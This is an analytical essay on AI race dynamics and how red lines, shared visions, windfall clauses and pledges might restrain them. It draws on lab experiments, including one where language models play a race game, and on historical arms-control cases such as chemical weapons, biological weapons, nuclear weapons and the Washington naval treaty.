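Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories by closing loopholes in chip controls and preventing distillation attacks. In these attacks, a laboratory collects answers from a rival's model to copy its abilities. Anthropic wants this lead partly for safety reasons. It expects that if Chinese and American laboratories are neck and neck, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

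Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, because its leader chooses more safety when the runner-up is further behind. But a lead over China would not widen the gaps between American companies. Anthropic's preferred scenario also offers China little. Chinese laboratories would get comparable models a year or two late, and Chinese companies would compete for few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead. A Chinese official might conclude that China should catch up before the talks begin. Chip controls could still slow China more than a push to catch up would speed it up, but the restraint would then come from the chip shortage rather than the vision.

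### An American prize and a Chinese public good

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) ties the benefits of AI more closely to victory. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and promises that winning will bring a golden age "for the American people", with new drugs, materials and energy sources. In the game, nearly all of this adds to w, and the plan offers little to reward a developer that slows down. Other countries can share in the benefits by joining an American alliance and adopting American hardware, models and standards, while the United States tries to keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The plan treats regulation mostly as an obstacle, although it also calls for research into controlling AI and for testing whether frontier models threaten national security.

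In the same month, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The plan promised developing countries support with infrastructure, training and data. The Chinese government also proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. In July 2026, Chinese government departments followed with measures to improve access to computing power and promote open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

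As written, the Chinese vision doesn't require anyone to lose, but the plan doesn't call for anyone to slow down either. It calls for "bold experimentation" and faster construction of data centres, alongside risk assessments, testing and the sharing of information about threats. If developers received the benefits of cooperation whether or not they were careful, those benefits would add the same amount to all four payoffs in the game and would not change any developer's choice.

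China also has an interest in sharing, because it is short of advanced chips and the plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The offer may still be sincere, but American officials have a reason to discount it. Both governments want better medicine, education and industry. They do not share a vision, though, because they disagree about who should lead.

The language of these plans may matter even if it doesn't change the payoffs. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger separate from a race itself. They argued that such talk can create a climate of fear, which makes it harder to discuss how to develop AI well. It can also help start a real race, in which developers may cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict may rise. They explored other ways to describe AI, including as a shared good that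 countries develop together.

This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that racing can be self-fulfilling, since promising to win a race already gives a rival reason to expect haste. Anthropic also questions the word "race", because it suggests a finish line where one side conclusively wins. Without a finish line, a brief lead is worth less. Yet the same article refers to "the race for global AI leadership", which shows how hard the word is to avoid. Kinder language also has limits, since rivals will stop believing a government that talks of a shared good while building as fast as it can.

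### The Race to the Top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a vision of how companies should compete. It relies on the competition for recruits and on other companies adopting the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Anthropic also publishes analyses of risk to help society oversee the industry. Amodei insists that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

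In the game, if recruits and customers reward a careful developer whatever its rival does, the reward deters rushing as much as an equal penalty would, and nobody has to catch or punish violators. But people can reward only what they can see. A recruit can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it cut short the testing of its last model. Competitors could copy the visible practices without slowing down.

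In November 2026, Amodei acknowledged a further difficulty, writing that a leading company has more power to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

In his newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race on safety, and that this induces others to race to superintelligence too. The trade might be a good one if Anthropic's practices were safe enough for superintelligence, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also pointed to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up first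 place and keep some of its influence.

Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruitment but sees how candidates' accounts of it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might credit a practice that had little to do with their decision to join, and other companies would then overestimate its importance. He also thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

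Much of this dispute depends on how much Anthropic's position at the front speeds up the field and how much safer it makes competitors. Nobody has measured either effect. If competitors would have reached the same capabilities a few weeks later, Anthropic's lead does little harm. The short leads in Epoch AI's data fit that view, but leads would also be short if the companies were constantly pushing one another to move faster.

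### The Windfall Clause

A company can turn a vision of shared prosperity into a binding promise. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits from AI that reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A company that doubts it will ever earn that much gives up little by signing, so it may be willing to sign early.

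Suppose a developer that rushes alone has to give t to its careful rival. Rushing alone then yields 4 − t and being careful alone yields −1 + t, so t has to pass the same thresholds as a penalty, 1 and 2. But to enforce this transfer, outsiders only need to audit the winner's profits, which is much easier than proving that it rushed.

The actual proposal would work less well in this game, because the money would go to humanity at large and the losing company might get almost none of it. With t at 1.5, a developer would then need to be 80% confident that its rival would be careful, compared with 50% if the rival received the money. The clause would also take money from careful companies, so it would discourage rushing only if a lone winner had to pay more than companies that shared the market. That would happen if the rate rose with profits. And a winner would keep any military or political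 power that came with its lead.

OpenAI once had a related limit, a cap on shareholders' returns. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a way to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Signatories of a windfall clause would also be tempted to drop it, especially once huge profits came within reach. The clause would therefore have to be a contract that a company's later owners and managers could not cancel on their own.

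## What do people do in experiments on races, pledges and limits?

The models so far assume that each developer works out what is best for itself and expects its rivals to do the same. Experiments show what people do when money is at stake, although most players are students or paid online volunteers playing for a few pounds or euros.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took their company forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took it forward one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for a safe move,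 and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players tied for the lead split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which could wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves a player had made, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a player who always chose the unsafe move. The table shows what a player could expect from a race of average length, nine rounds, if both players stuck to one kind of move.

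| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by rushing, whatever the rival does, and two players who both rush earn slightly more than two careful ones. When the maximum is 60% or 90%, a player earns more by rushing only if the rival also rushes, as in an assurance game. Players could also vary their moves, for example by copying the rival's last move. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this, the only equilibrium at 90% was to start with a safe move and then copy the rival. The equilibria at 10% and 60% began with an unsafe move.

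People rushed in all three treatments. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They rushed that often at 90% even though two players who always rushed could each expect about a ninth of what two careful players would get.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves. Both predictions failed. They added the 10% treatment later. Players rushed significantly more in it, but 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference in rushing was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

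The findings about competition, including the one in the title, came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns not predicted in advance. After a player made a safe move, their odds of rushing next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just rushed. After a round in which both had been safe, the odds of rushing were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. In the model registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly missed significance. The evidence that people copy a rival's rushing is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them rush, but neither is firm.

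The experiment did not test red lines or shared visions. Players could not talk, make promises or agree on a limit. They still rushed, even though they could see every move their rival had made and how much risk it had built up. AI developers can see far less of one another. Only the winner faced the danger in the experiment, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and the public. Players might be more careful if a setback hurt both of them, or less careful if it mostly hurt strangers.

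### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. The three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

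Most of the models also varied much less than people from one race to the next. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, both of which began with a safe move from each side. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did, rushing almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

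The models' instructions also had a large effect. Telling a model to play an executive who is very willing to take risks, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play. The researchers also wrote instructions for an executive who believes that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, which comes close to a shared vision, but their main analysis of roles covers only attitudes to risk.

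Using these models as substitutes for people in research on racing would be a mistake. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and they found signs that a model may not follow the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### A known danger point and an uncertain one

Capability thresholds resemble a problem that economists have studied with climate change in mind, in which a group must cooperate to avoid crossing a danger point.

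In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Germany played a game in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each to contribute to the group. Each member received €0.05 for every chip contributed. If the group contributed too few, every member lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

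In half of the groups, players knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the loss. In the other half, they knew only that a random draw would set the number between 100 and 200. Some groups in each half were also unsure how large the loss would be, which made little difference. When players knew the number, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When they did not, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

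The incentives explain much of this. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and everyone else contributes 15. A player who contributes nothing saves €6 but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the danger point could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from that reduction plus the usual 5 cents, so an expensive chip returns 20 cents but costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

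Uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. Players who did not know the danger point pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than the roughly 15 pledged by players who did. But their groups contributed 77 to 80 chips, about half the 151 to 156 contributed by groups that knew the danger point.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers, Barrett and Dannenberg, measured how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail. If the range of possible tipping points is ten chips wide, each expensive chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only 75 cents, which is less than it costs even with the extra 5 cents. They therefore predicted from theory that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than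 about 16 chips, and tested this with ten groups of ten students for each range.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results at the two extremes match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows, where outcomes change abruptly. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain of safety still had at least a 30% chance of it. When the range was only slightly wider, no group avoided disaster.

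Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to become dangerous, and specialists' estimates differ by far more than a few percent. These experiments suggest that a lot depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can see the safety threshold. Developers could still agree on a number, such as a particular score on Altman and Brockman's tests. But in the laboratory, players stopped at 150 because they were sure to suffer the loss if they fell short. If a developer crossed an agreed score and nothing happened, its rivals would have little reason to stop there. The agreement would then need a penalty to deter developers as the certain loss deterred the players. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change and recommend enforcement, for example through trade restrictions.

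These games differ from AI development in how much depends on one participant. In the games, ten people's contributions add up, so others can often make up for one person's shortfall, whereas a single AI developer could cross a dangerous threshold for everyone. Even in the games, both groups that knew the danger point and still suffered the loss did so because one member contributed far less than they had pledged.

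*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises later experiments, reports that people cooperate more when the threshold for danger is uncertain than when there is no threshold. Warnings about AI may therefore produce some restraint even if nobody knows where the danger begins, though perhaps too little to avoid it.

### Pledges that others can grade

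Peer pressure might make people keep their promises even if the danger point is uncertain. The Paris climate agreement relies partly on this idea, since countries set their own targets and others then review them. Barrett and Dannenberg tested it with 39 groups of five students in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016).

Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, so a group had 100. If the group contributed 50 or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100. The groups chose a target, each player made a pledge, and players then contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. Everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect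 anyone's payment.

Review raised targets and pledges but had no statistically significant effect on contributions. Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without review, and about 92 when they knew that grading would take place before or after the contributions. Contributions rose most when grading came at the end, by 19%. In every treatment, the average pledge was below the target and the average contribution was below the pledge.

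The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each treatment, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A rise of 19% would matter if it were real, since it accompanied a fall in the average chance of disaster from 84% to 62%. But most of the danger remained. Anyone who looked only at the pledges would have overestimated the review's success, and observers could make the same mistake with AI companies' promises.

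Players who pledged more got better grades before anyone had contributed, but at the end they got worse grades than players who had contributed the same amount but had pledged less. Players also gave themselves better grades than the others gave them.

Players' contributions were closely related to what they expected from others. For each additional chip that a player expected the others to contribute on average, the player contributed about 0.8 more. Visible free riding could reduce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six least successful averaged more than one each. In those six groups, players who had been willing to cooperate contributed less in the second stage. Fernández Domingos and Han's players seem to have reacted similarly to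 a rival's unsafe moves.

Other experiments on non-binding pledges have had mixed results. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, studied a stricter arrangement, in which pledges took effect only if every member of the group approved them. Theory predicted that this would help only if people were uncertain about the value of future payoffs, but it made groups more efficient in every setting they tried. A player could offer a large contribution without the risk of being the only one to make it. This supports conditional commitments between AI developers, but the experimenters carried out the approved pledges, so players could not break them.

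### The name of the game

A vision might change behaviour merely by changing how people see their situation. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told some players it was called the Wall Street Game and others that it was called the Community Game. The rules and payoffs were identical. About two-thirds of players cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. The researchers found a similar effect among Israeli pilots.

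People who knew the players tried to predict who would cooperate, but they did no better than chance and greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), most players also ended the Wall Street Game with fewer points, both individually and together.

This is some of the best evidence for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race can help to start one. But the name might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tested these explanations in *Social framing effects: Preferences or beliefs?* (2012). They called a prisoner's dilemma either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game, and again the community name led to more cooperation. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should also have worked when only one of the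 two players had a choice to make, but it made no difference then. It also made no difference when the players moved in turn. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the names had changed what people believed about each other.

If the same is true of AI developers, a shared vision should matter most when they cannot see what their rivals are doing, and less once embedded evaluators or other verification can show them. It might help at the start of an agreement, before anyone has a record to judge. In the laboratory, though, a neutral experimenter gave both players the same name for the game, and each could assume that the other had heard it. When one company describes AI as a common project, its rivals may see an attempt to slow them down. A joint statement by several developers would be closer to the experiment.

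### Common goals at a summer camp and at work

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran the classic study of common goals between hostile groups at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys, aged about 11, into two groups that called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, then held a tournament with prizes that only one group could win. The groups insulted each other, burned flags and raided each other's cabins.

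Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not end the hostility. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. Relations improved after several of these. At the end of the tournament, fewer than one in ten of the friends the boys named were from the other group. By the end of the camp, the share was about 36% for the Rattlers and 23% for the Eagles.

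The psychologist and writer Gina Perry examined the records for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018) and found reasons to distrust the result. Sherif had tried a similar study in New York State in 1953, where the boys had made friends before he separated them. They refused to turn on one another, even though the staff tried to provoke them, and he ended the study early. Perry argued that the staff at Robbers Cave also encouraged the hostility. The Robbers Cave study had only two groups and no comparison camp without shared problems, so the boys there might have made peace anyway.

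Even on Sherif's account, the comparison with AI is loose. The shared problems came after the tournament ended, so the study does not show that a common goal can calm rivals who are still competing for a prize. The boys also needed one another's help to get the water running, whereas a frontier developer may believe it can cure diseases or build superintelligence without its competitors' help. Preventing an AI disaster is a better candidate for a common goal, because one careless company could cause one however careful the others were.

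There is better evidence that a vision can help people in the same organisation work together. In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (2014), Carton, Murphy and Clark studied 151 hospitals and ran an experiment with 62 groups of full-time employees. Performance was best when leaders described the future in vivid images and named only a few values. The researchers attributed this to a shared sense of the final goal, which made coordination easier. For example, a leader who describes children's faces as they open a toy gives toy designers a clearer goal than one who talks about excellence.

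Many visions of AI list dozens of benefits and principles, and this research suggests that a few concrete scenes would guide people better. But the hospital staff and the employees were already on the same side. A clear vision could just as well help each AI company coordinate its own people and move faster against the others.

### A race with a red line, a vision, both or neither

None of these experiments compares races in which the players have a red line, a shared vision, both or neither. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdown as useful extensions of their work, and their race could be the basis for this comparison.

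Before the first round, some pairs would read a limit on both players, such as no more than two unsafe moves each. Others would read a short description of a good outcome for both companies and the public. A third group would read both texts, and a fourth would read a neutral text of the same length. Payoffs would be the same in all four groups, so any difference in play would come from the texts. Players would also earn a small reward for correctly guessing their rival's next move, and their guesses would show whether the texts had changed their expectations. If the description of a good outcome only made winning seem more valuable, unsafe moves should increase.

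Further treatments could add a penalty for breaking the limit, or share part of the prize with the loser. In some races, a setback should also hurt both players. Judging by how much players differed in the 2026 race, each treatment would need roughly 90 to 180 people to detect a change of ten percentage points in unsafe moves, depending on how similar partners' choices were. Testing whether a red line and a vision together do more than the sum of their separate effects would take about twice as many people.

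## Have red lines held between rival states?

Rival states have tried to limit one another's weapons for more than a century, with far more at stake than in an experiment. They have used two kinds of red line, threats and mutual prohibitions. A state makes a threat when it warns another that it will respond to a certain act, as President Barack Obama did in 2012 when he warned Syria's government against using chemical weapons. In a mutual prohibition, each side gives up the same thing, as when the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries agreed in 1972 not to make biological weapons.

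A threat works only if the other side believes it. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, pointed out that an adversary can ignore a public red line, and the state that drew it must then act or back down. *Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War against Ukraine* concludes that Russia's nuclear threats had some success in limiting Western military aid, although Ukraine's supporters resisted them.

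A mutual prohibition, like an assurance game, depends more on each side expecting the other to comply than on threats of punishment. AI developers' red lines are mostly attempts at mutual prohibition, because a company has few ways to punish a rival. Governments can use both threats and mutual prohibitions. In practice the two overlap, since a state may keep a mutual promise mainly because it fears the consequences of breaking it.

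### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how rivals can settle on a limit without negotiating. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes puzzles in which people had to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. When Schelling asked them to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York City, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person picked the answer they expected the other to expect. Schelling called such answers focal points, and admitted that his sample was unscientific.

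He thought that limits in war work similarly. Two armies that want to use only "some gas" have to settle how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" raises none of these questions. He concluded that a limit reached without full negotiation has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War, both sides could recognise the difference between nuclear and other weapons, but would have struggled to agree silently on a maximum size for a nuclear bomb.

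On this view, a limit's authority depends on what each side expects of the other. A very small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than ordinary artillery, but using it would still matter, because nobody would know where the next limit was. Schelling therefore thought that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might destroy the limit permanently.

AI developers can talk to one another, so they depend less on focal points, though Schelling believed that these still matter somewhat in open negotiations. He also argued that one side can create a focal point alone. If a passenger remarks that after a parachute jump he would head for the highest hill, his companion will probably go there to meet him, even if she hates climbing. Similarly, a capability threshold that one developer publishes could become the common one if no rival suggests another. But the parachutists both want to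 meet, and a developer that wants to win has no similar reason to accept a rival's threshold.

Many proposed limits on AI capabilities are matters of degree. A list by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) includes the ability to "dramatically accelerate" the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, and the ability to help a "moderately resourced" state programme build far more damaging chemical or biological weapons. Two developers could interpret these phrases differently. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends that red lines for AI be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere.

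A numerical threshold would be clearer. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* suggests halting once METR estimates that models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. It concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Developers could agree on it anyway, but a model that can do ten-week tasks would not look very different from one that can do eight-week tasks. A developer could therefore go slightly over the limit without seeming to have done anything drastic.

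### How states get around red lines

The political scientist Dan Altman argued in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) that states often gain more by finding weaknesses in an adversary's red line than by proving that they are willing to fight. They exploit these weaknesses with a fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defined as taking a limited gain without permission and hoping that the adversary will give in instead of escalating. He compared it to grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he won't attack to get it back.

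A red line can have four weaknesses. If it is arbitrary, a rival can go a little beyond it and then a little further. If it is imprecise, the two sides can disagree about what it forbids. If it is incomplete, a rival can make the same gain another way. If it is unverifiable, outsiders cannot see whether a rival has crossed it.

Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were of islands lying between two countries or of places where the border was ambiguous. Of the 36 island seizures he counted in that period, only that of the Falklands provoked a war. These figures leave out the many ambiguous places that nobody seized, so they cannot show how often a weak line fails. But they suggest that states wanting to expand look for weak lines first.

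A state can exploit gaps in a red line only if its adversary is reluctant to respond. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* argues that Altman's account largely fails for India and Pakistan because both are fairly willing to use force. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied undefended positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India attacked as soon as it found the troops, and Pakistan lost the positions.

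AI developers may be more like the states in Altman's account. *Salami Tactics* (2021), which examines expansion by repeated small steps, finds that such steps are more attractive when the other side would lose a lot by retaliating and probably could not reverse them. Both conditions often hold in AI. A developer cannot easily retaliate against a rival except by speeding up its own work, and once a rival's engineers know how to train a better model, nobody can take that knowledge away. Clearer wording would help with only some of this, and Altman called a clear declaratory policy "no panacea".

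### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not provide for inspections or limit how much gas countries could make and store. Many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first.

In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on any large scale against one another's armies, even though Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Nazi Germany did, however, murder enormous numbers of people in gas chambers.

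The Protocol may have contributed to this restraint, but fear of retaliation explains much of it. In 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Gas was also awkward for armies that wanted to advance quickly. Countries that could not retaliate with gas had much less protection. Italy and Iraq were both parties to the Protocol, but Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s. Japan, which had signed without ratifying, used gas in China. Schelling's argument can explain why the European powers settled on "no gas" and not some complicated compromise, but it does not explain why they wanted a limit. Their stockpiles of gas were probably a more important reason for that than the treaty.

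The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 outlawed making and keeping chemical weapons and set up an international inspectorate. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. This is the best evidence in these cases that a mutual prohibition can end possession as well as use. But the convention came when the largest military powers had less need of the weapons, and the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in England in 2018 suggests that not every country declared everything.

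Syria had not joined the Convention when Obama issued his warning. He said that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which left it unclear how much movement or use would cross the line and what he would do. Reports of small attacks followed, and in June 2013 the United States responded only by promising the rebels more help. That August, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Obama prepared to bomb Syria but asked Congress to approve it first. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

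Obama's threat soon produced a concession that air strikes alone probably could not have, though his critics believe he damaged American credibility by not striking. The concession was incomplete, and Syrian forces went on to attack with chlorine, an industrial chemical that was not part of the declared stockpile, although the Convention forbids using it as a weapon. They used sarin again in April 2017, and the United States responded by firing missiles at a Syrian air base. After another chemical attack a year later, the United States, Britain and France launched strikes. It is hard to blame the later attacks entirely on Obama's decision, since the 2018 attack came after an American president had enforced the line.

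### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, so it covered much earlier stages of weapons work than the Geneva Protocol had. But it allowed work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, and it had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged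 it in 1992.

Outsiders could hardly tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, because both can use the same germs and equipment. The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a former leader of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991. Institutional momentum and the hope of a military advantage could also explain the programme, so inspections might not have prevented it.

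The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969 and kept to this even while it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. But it gave up relatively little, because American officials doubted that the weapons were of much military use, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty obliges the nuclear powers to refrain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits which countries may have the weapons, not whether they may use them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that nuclear use has become so stigmatised that there is something like a taboo against it. A real taboo should hold even when people see an advantage in breaking it, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains.

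The rival explanation is deterrence. It accounts well for why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons against each other, but less well for American restraint against North Vietnam or Soviet restraint in Afghanistan, where the opponent had none. Leaders may still have feared that the other superpower would intervene or that allies would withdraw support. They may also have seen few targets worth a nuclear strike.

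In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested the nuclear taboo with a survey experiment on the American public and found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. People's views depended mostly on how militarily useful the weapons would be, and support rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Those who objected worried mainly that an American strike would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons. That worry is closer to Schelling's idea of a useful tradition than to a taboo.

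Later surveys suggest the same. Sagan and Valentino gave three nationally representative groups of Americans invented news articles about a war with Iran, modelled on the choice over Japan in 1945. According to Washington Monthly, the results suggested that Americans do not treat first use of nuclear weapons as taboo when prompted in certain fairly realistic ways. Schwartz (2024) examined the old belief that people would accept nuclear use by their own government but condemn it by others. An article for Lawfare reported that between 37% and 54% of those surveyed in the United States and India supported a nuclear attack, even when a foreign country carried it out. The imaginary targets had no nuclear weapons, so nuclear retaliation was less of a concern.

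Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticised earlier experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. The respondents were also members of the public, and a president who has to order a nuclear strike might feel a stronger inhibition than they do. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on survey experiments that began in 2019, warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis, because attitudes depend so much on the situation and the individual. These surveys make it unlikely that public revulsion alone has prevented nuclear war, but they cannot show how much of the restraint came from fear and how much from a norm among leaders.

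Whatever its cause, the restraint did not extend to production. By the mid-1980s, the world's nuclear arsenals had grown to about 70,000 warheads.

### The Washington naval limits

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, they also agreed to build no new ones for ten years. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. AI developers rarely take such visible and expensive steps. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was difficult to hide.

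The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to eight inches, but not how many a country could build. The navies soon competed in cruisers, building most of them close to the maximum size. Tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into large aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war.

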